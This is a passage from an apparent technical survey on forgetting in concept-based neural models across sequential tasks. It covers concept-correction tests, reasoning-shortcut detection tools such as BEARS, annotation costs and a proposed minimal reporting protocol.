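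Correcting concepts by hand can distinguish several faults at once. The experimenter replaces all predicted concepts with the true ones and measures label accuracy again:

- If it rises to the level that a top layer trained on true concepts reaches, the concepts were wrong and the top layer is sound.
- If it was low and stays low, the top layer has forgotten how to use the concepts.
- If it falls, the top layer has adapted to drifted concepts or relies on leakage.
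- If no label changes even though many concepts did, the label bypasses the concepts.

In the invented matrix, this test would separate task 1 from task 2 without any earlier measurements. It couldn't separate task 2 from task 3, because it doesn't show whether the model ever learned the concepts. It is also of little use for evaluating DeepProbLog on digit addition, since the fixed rule always turns the true digits into the right sum.

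For ordinary CBMs trained once, Parisini and colleagues regard a poor result after concepts are corrected as proof of leakage, but a good result doesn't rule leakage out. In a sequence of tasks, a poor result may also come from forgetting in the top layer. They also warn that concept embedding models, the type used on KANDY, can respond better to corrections when they leak more. Correcting many concepts one by one takes a lot of computation because the order matters, but replacing them all at once avoids this.

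Localisation scores depend heavily on the method that produces the saliency map. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of the positive saliency for a bird concept falls inside the annotated region. For the same ordinary CBM, the share was 28% with Grad-CAM, 65% with Guided Grad-CAM and 22% with a method that multiplies the input by its gradient. The ranking of models also changed with the method. An experimenter who switches methods between tasks could therefore mistake the difference for drift.

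### Flagging shortcuts without concept labels

Some tools can detect possible reasoning shortcuts before anyone annotates a concept. The benchmark suite rsbench, which includes a version of CLE4EVR, has a program that counts how many shortcuts a set of rules and training combinations allows. For the even digits of MNAdd-Shortcut, such a count gives five shortcuts besides the correct reading. The designer can then add a training combination or decide which concepts to annotate.

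BEARS (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) works on trained models. It trains several copies to fit the labels while encouraging them to disagree about the concepts, then averages their predictions. If the copies can disagree without making label errors, the labels don't determine the concepts.

Ideally, for a 4 and a 6, each of six copies would learn a different one of the six possible readings. Their average would then spread its confidence evenly over the six, which a single DeepProbLog model can't do. The user could take the low confidence in each reading as a warning.

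Both tools detect ambiguity rather than forgetting. They would still flag the even digits in MNAdd-Shortcut if the model read them correctly. In MNAdd-Seq they should find no shortcut within any task, yet models still forget the small digits. Agreement among the copies also doesn't prove that their concepts are correct, since the copies may share a bias, such as a tendency to mistake a 4 for a 9. The tools are most useful for choosing what to annotate when only a few annotations are possible.

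### Do concepts matter while the labels are right?

Wrong concepts do no harm when only the labels matter, nobody reads or corrects the concepts, and future images contain only familiar combinations of concepts. But an ordinary classifier would then do the job with less effort.

High label accuracy does not guarantee that a model has kept its concepts. On MNAdd-Shortcut, DER++ had higher label accuracy than COOL on the ordinary test but got only one in twenty unseen sums right. Marconato and colleagues argue that a concept's meaning has to stay the same because later tasks use it for other purposes. For example, a pedestrian on the road rules out certain routes whatever the location or weather.

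Wrong or leaking concepts also make human correction unsafe. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. The model may learn to encode information about spread in its score for tumour grade, and its labels could all be right until a doctor intervenes. A doctor who corrects the grade would also change the information about spread, and the recommendation could shift for a reason unrelated to the grade.

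### Is concept annotation too expensive?

Annotating every training image is often too expensive, but the experiments suggest that annotating a small share can be enough. In MNAdd-Shortcut, COOL reached a concept accuracy of 77.7% with about 30 annotated examples per task and 80.2% with ten times as many. In CLE4EVR, it reached 85.9% with about 12 examples per task and 87.9% with about 120. Storing the concept probabilities also takes little extra memory. For 1,000 digit pairs, COOL's buffer takes up 6.36 megabytes, about 1% more than ER's.

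Measuring concept accuracy takes even fewer annotations than training the concepts, because the same annotated test images can be reused after every task. With 100 images and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. That is too imprecise to compare two good methods, but precise enough to detect a drop of 30 points, and losses in the earlier cases were often that large.

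Rare attributes require annotators to label more photographs. If one bird in ten has webbed feet, 100 random photographs contain only about ten examples. Choosing photographs from species that usually have the attribute helps, but a person still needs to check each one, because labels copied from the species would give a high score to a model that had only memorised each species' usual attributes. Annotation also remains expensive in fields such as radiology, where only experts can do it.

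When concept labels are unavailable, a model can still be tested on unseen combinations, which requires only class labels. Measuring agreement with a vision-language model is also easy, but the measure inherits that model's mistakes. Comparing a unit's outputs on the same images after each task requires no labels, but it measures stability rather than correctness.

### A minimal reporting protocol

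The cases suggest that a study of forgetting in concept-based models should report at least the following:

1. *Label and concept accuracy on every task after every task*, without telling the model which task an image belongs to. This separates concepts that the model lost from concepts it never learned. For rare yes-or-no attributes, an F1 score should accompany the accuracy.
2. *Concept confusion matrices just after learning and at the end*, or, for yes-or-no attributes, a table showing which true attribute each unit follows most closely. These reveal swapped meanings that a retrained probe would miss.
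3. *Accuracy on unseen combinations*, with every possible label represented, unlike in CLE4EVR.
4. *Label accuracy with all concepts corrected*, after every task, if the model learns its top layer. The comparison should be a top layer trained on the true concepts.
5. *The same concept scores for a model trained on all tasks at once.* If that model also gets the concepts wrong, the sequence isn't the only cause.
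6. *The number and type of concept annotations*, including whether they describe individual images or whole classes.
7. *The score used to choose the training settings.* *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* shows why this matters. On birds and aircraft, changing the strength of regularisation in the concept layer affected recall of new concepts on old images more than it affected label accuracy. Choosing settings by label accuracy can therefore lead to worse concepts, so at least a small set of validation images should have concept labels.
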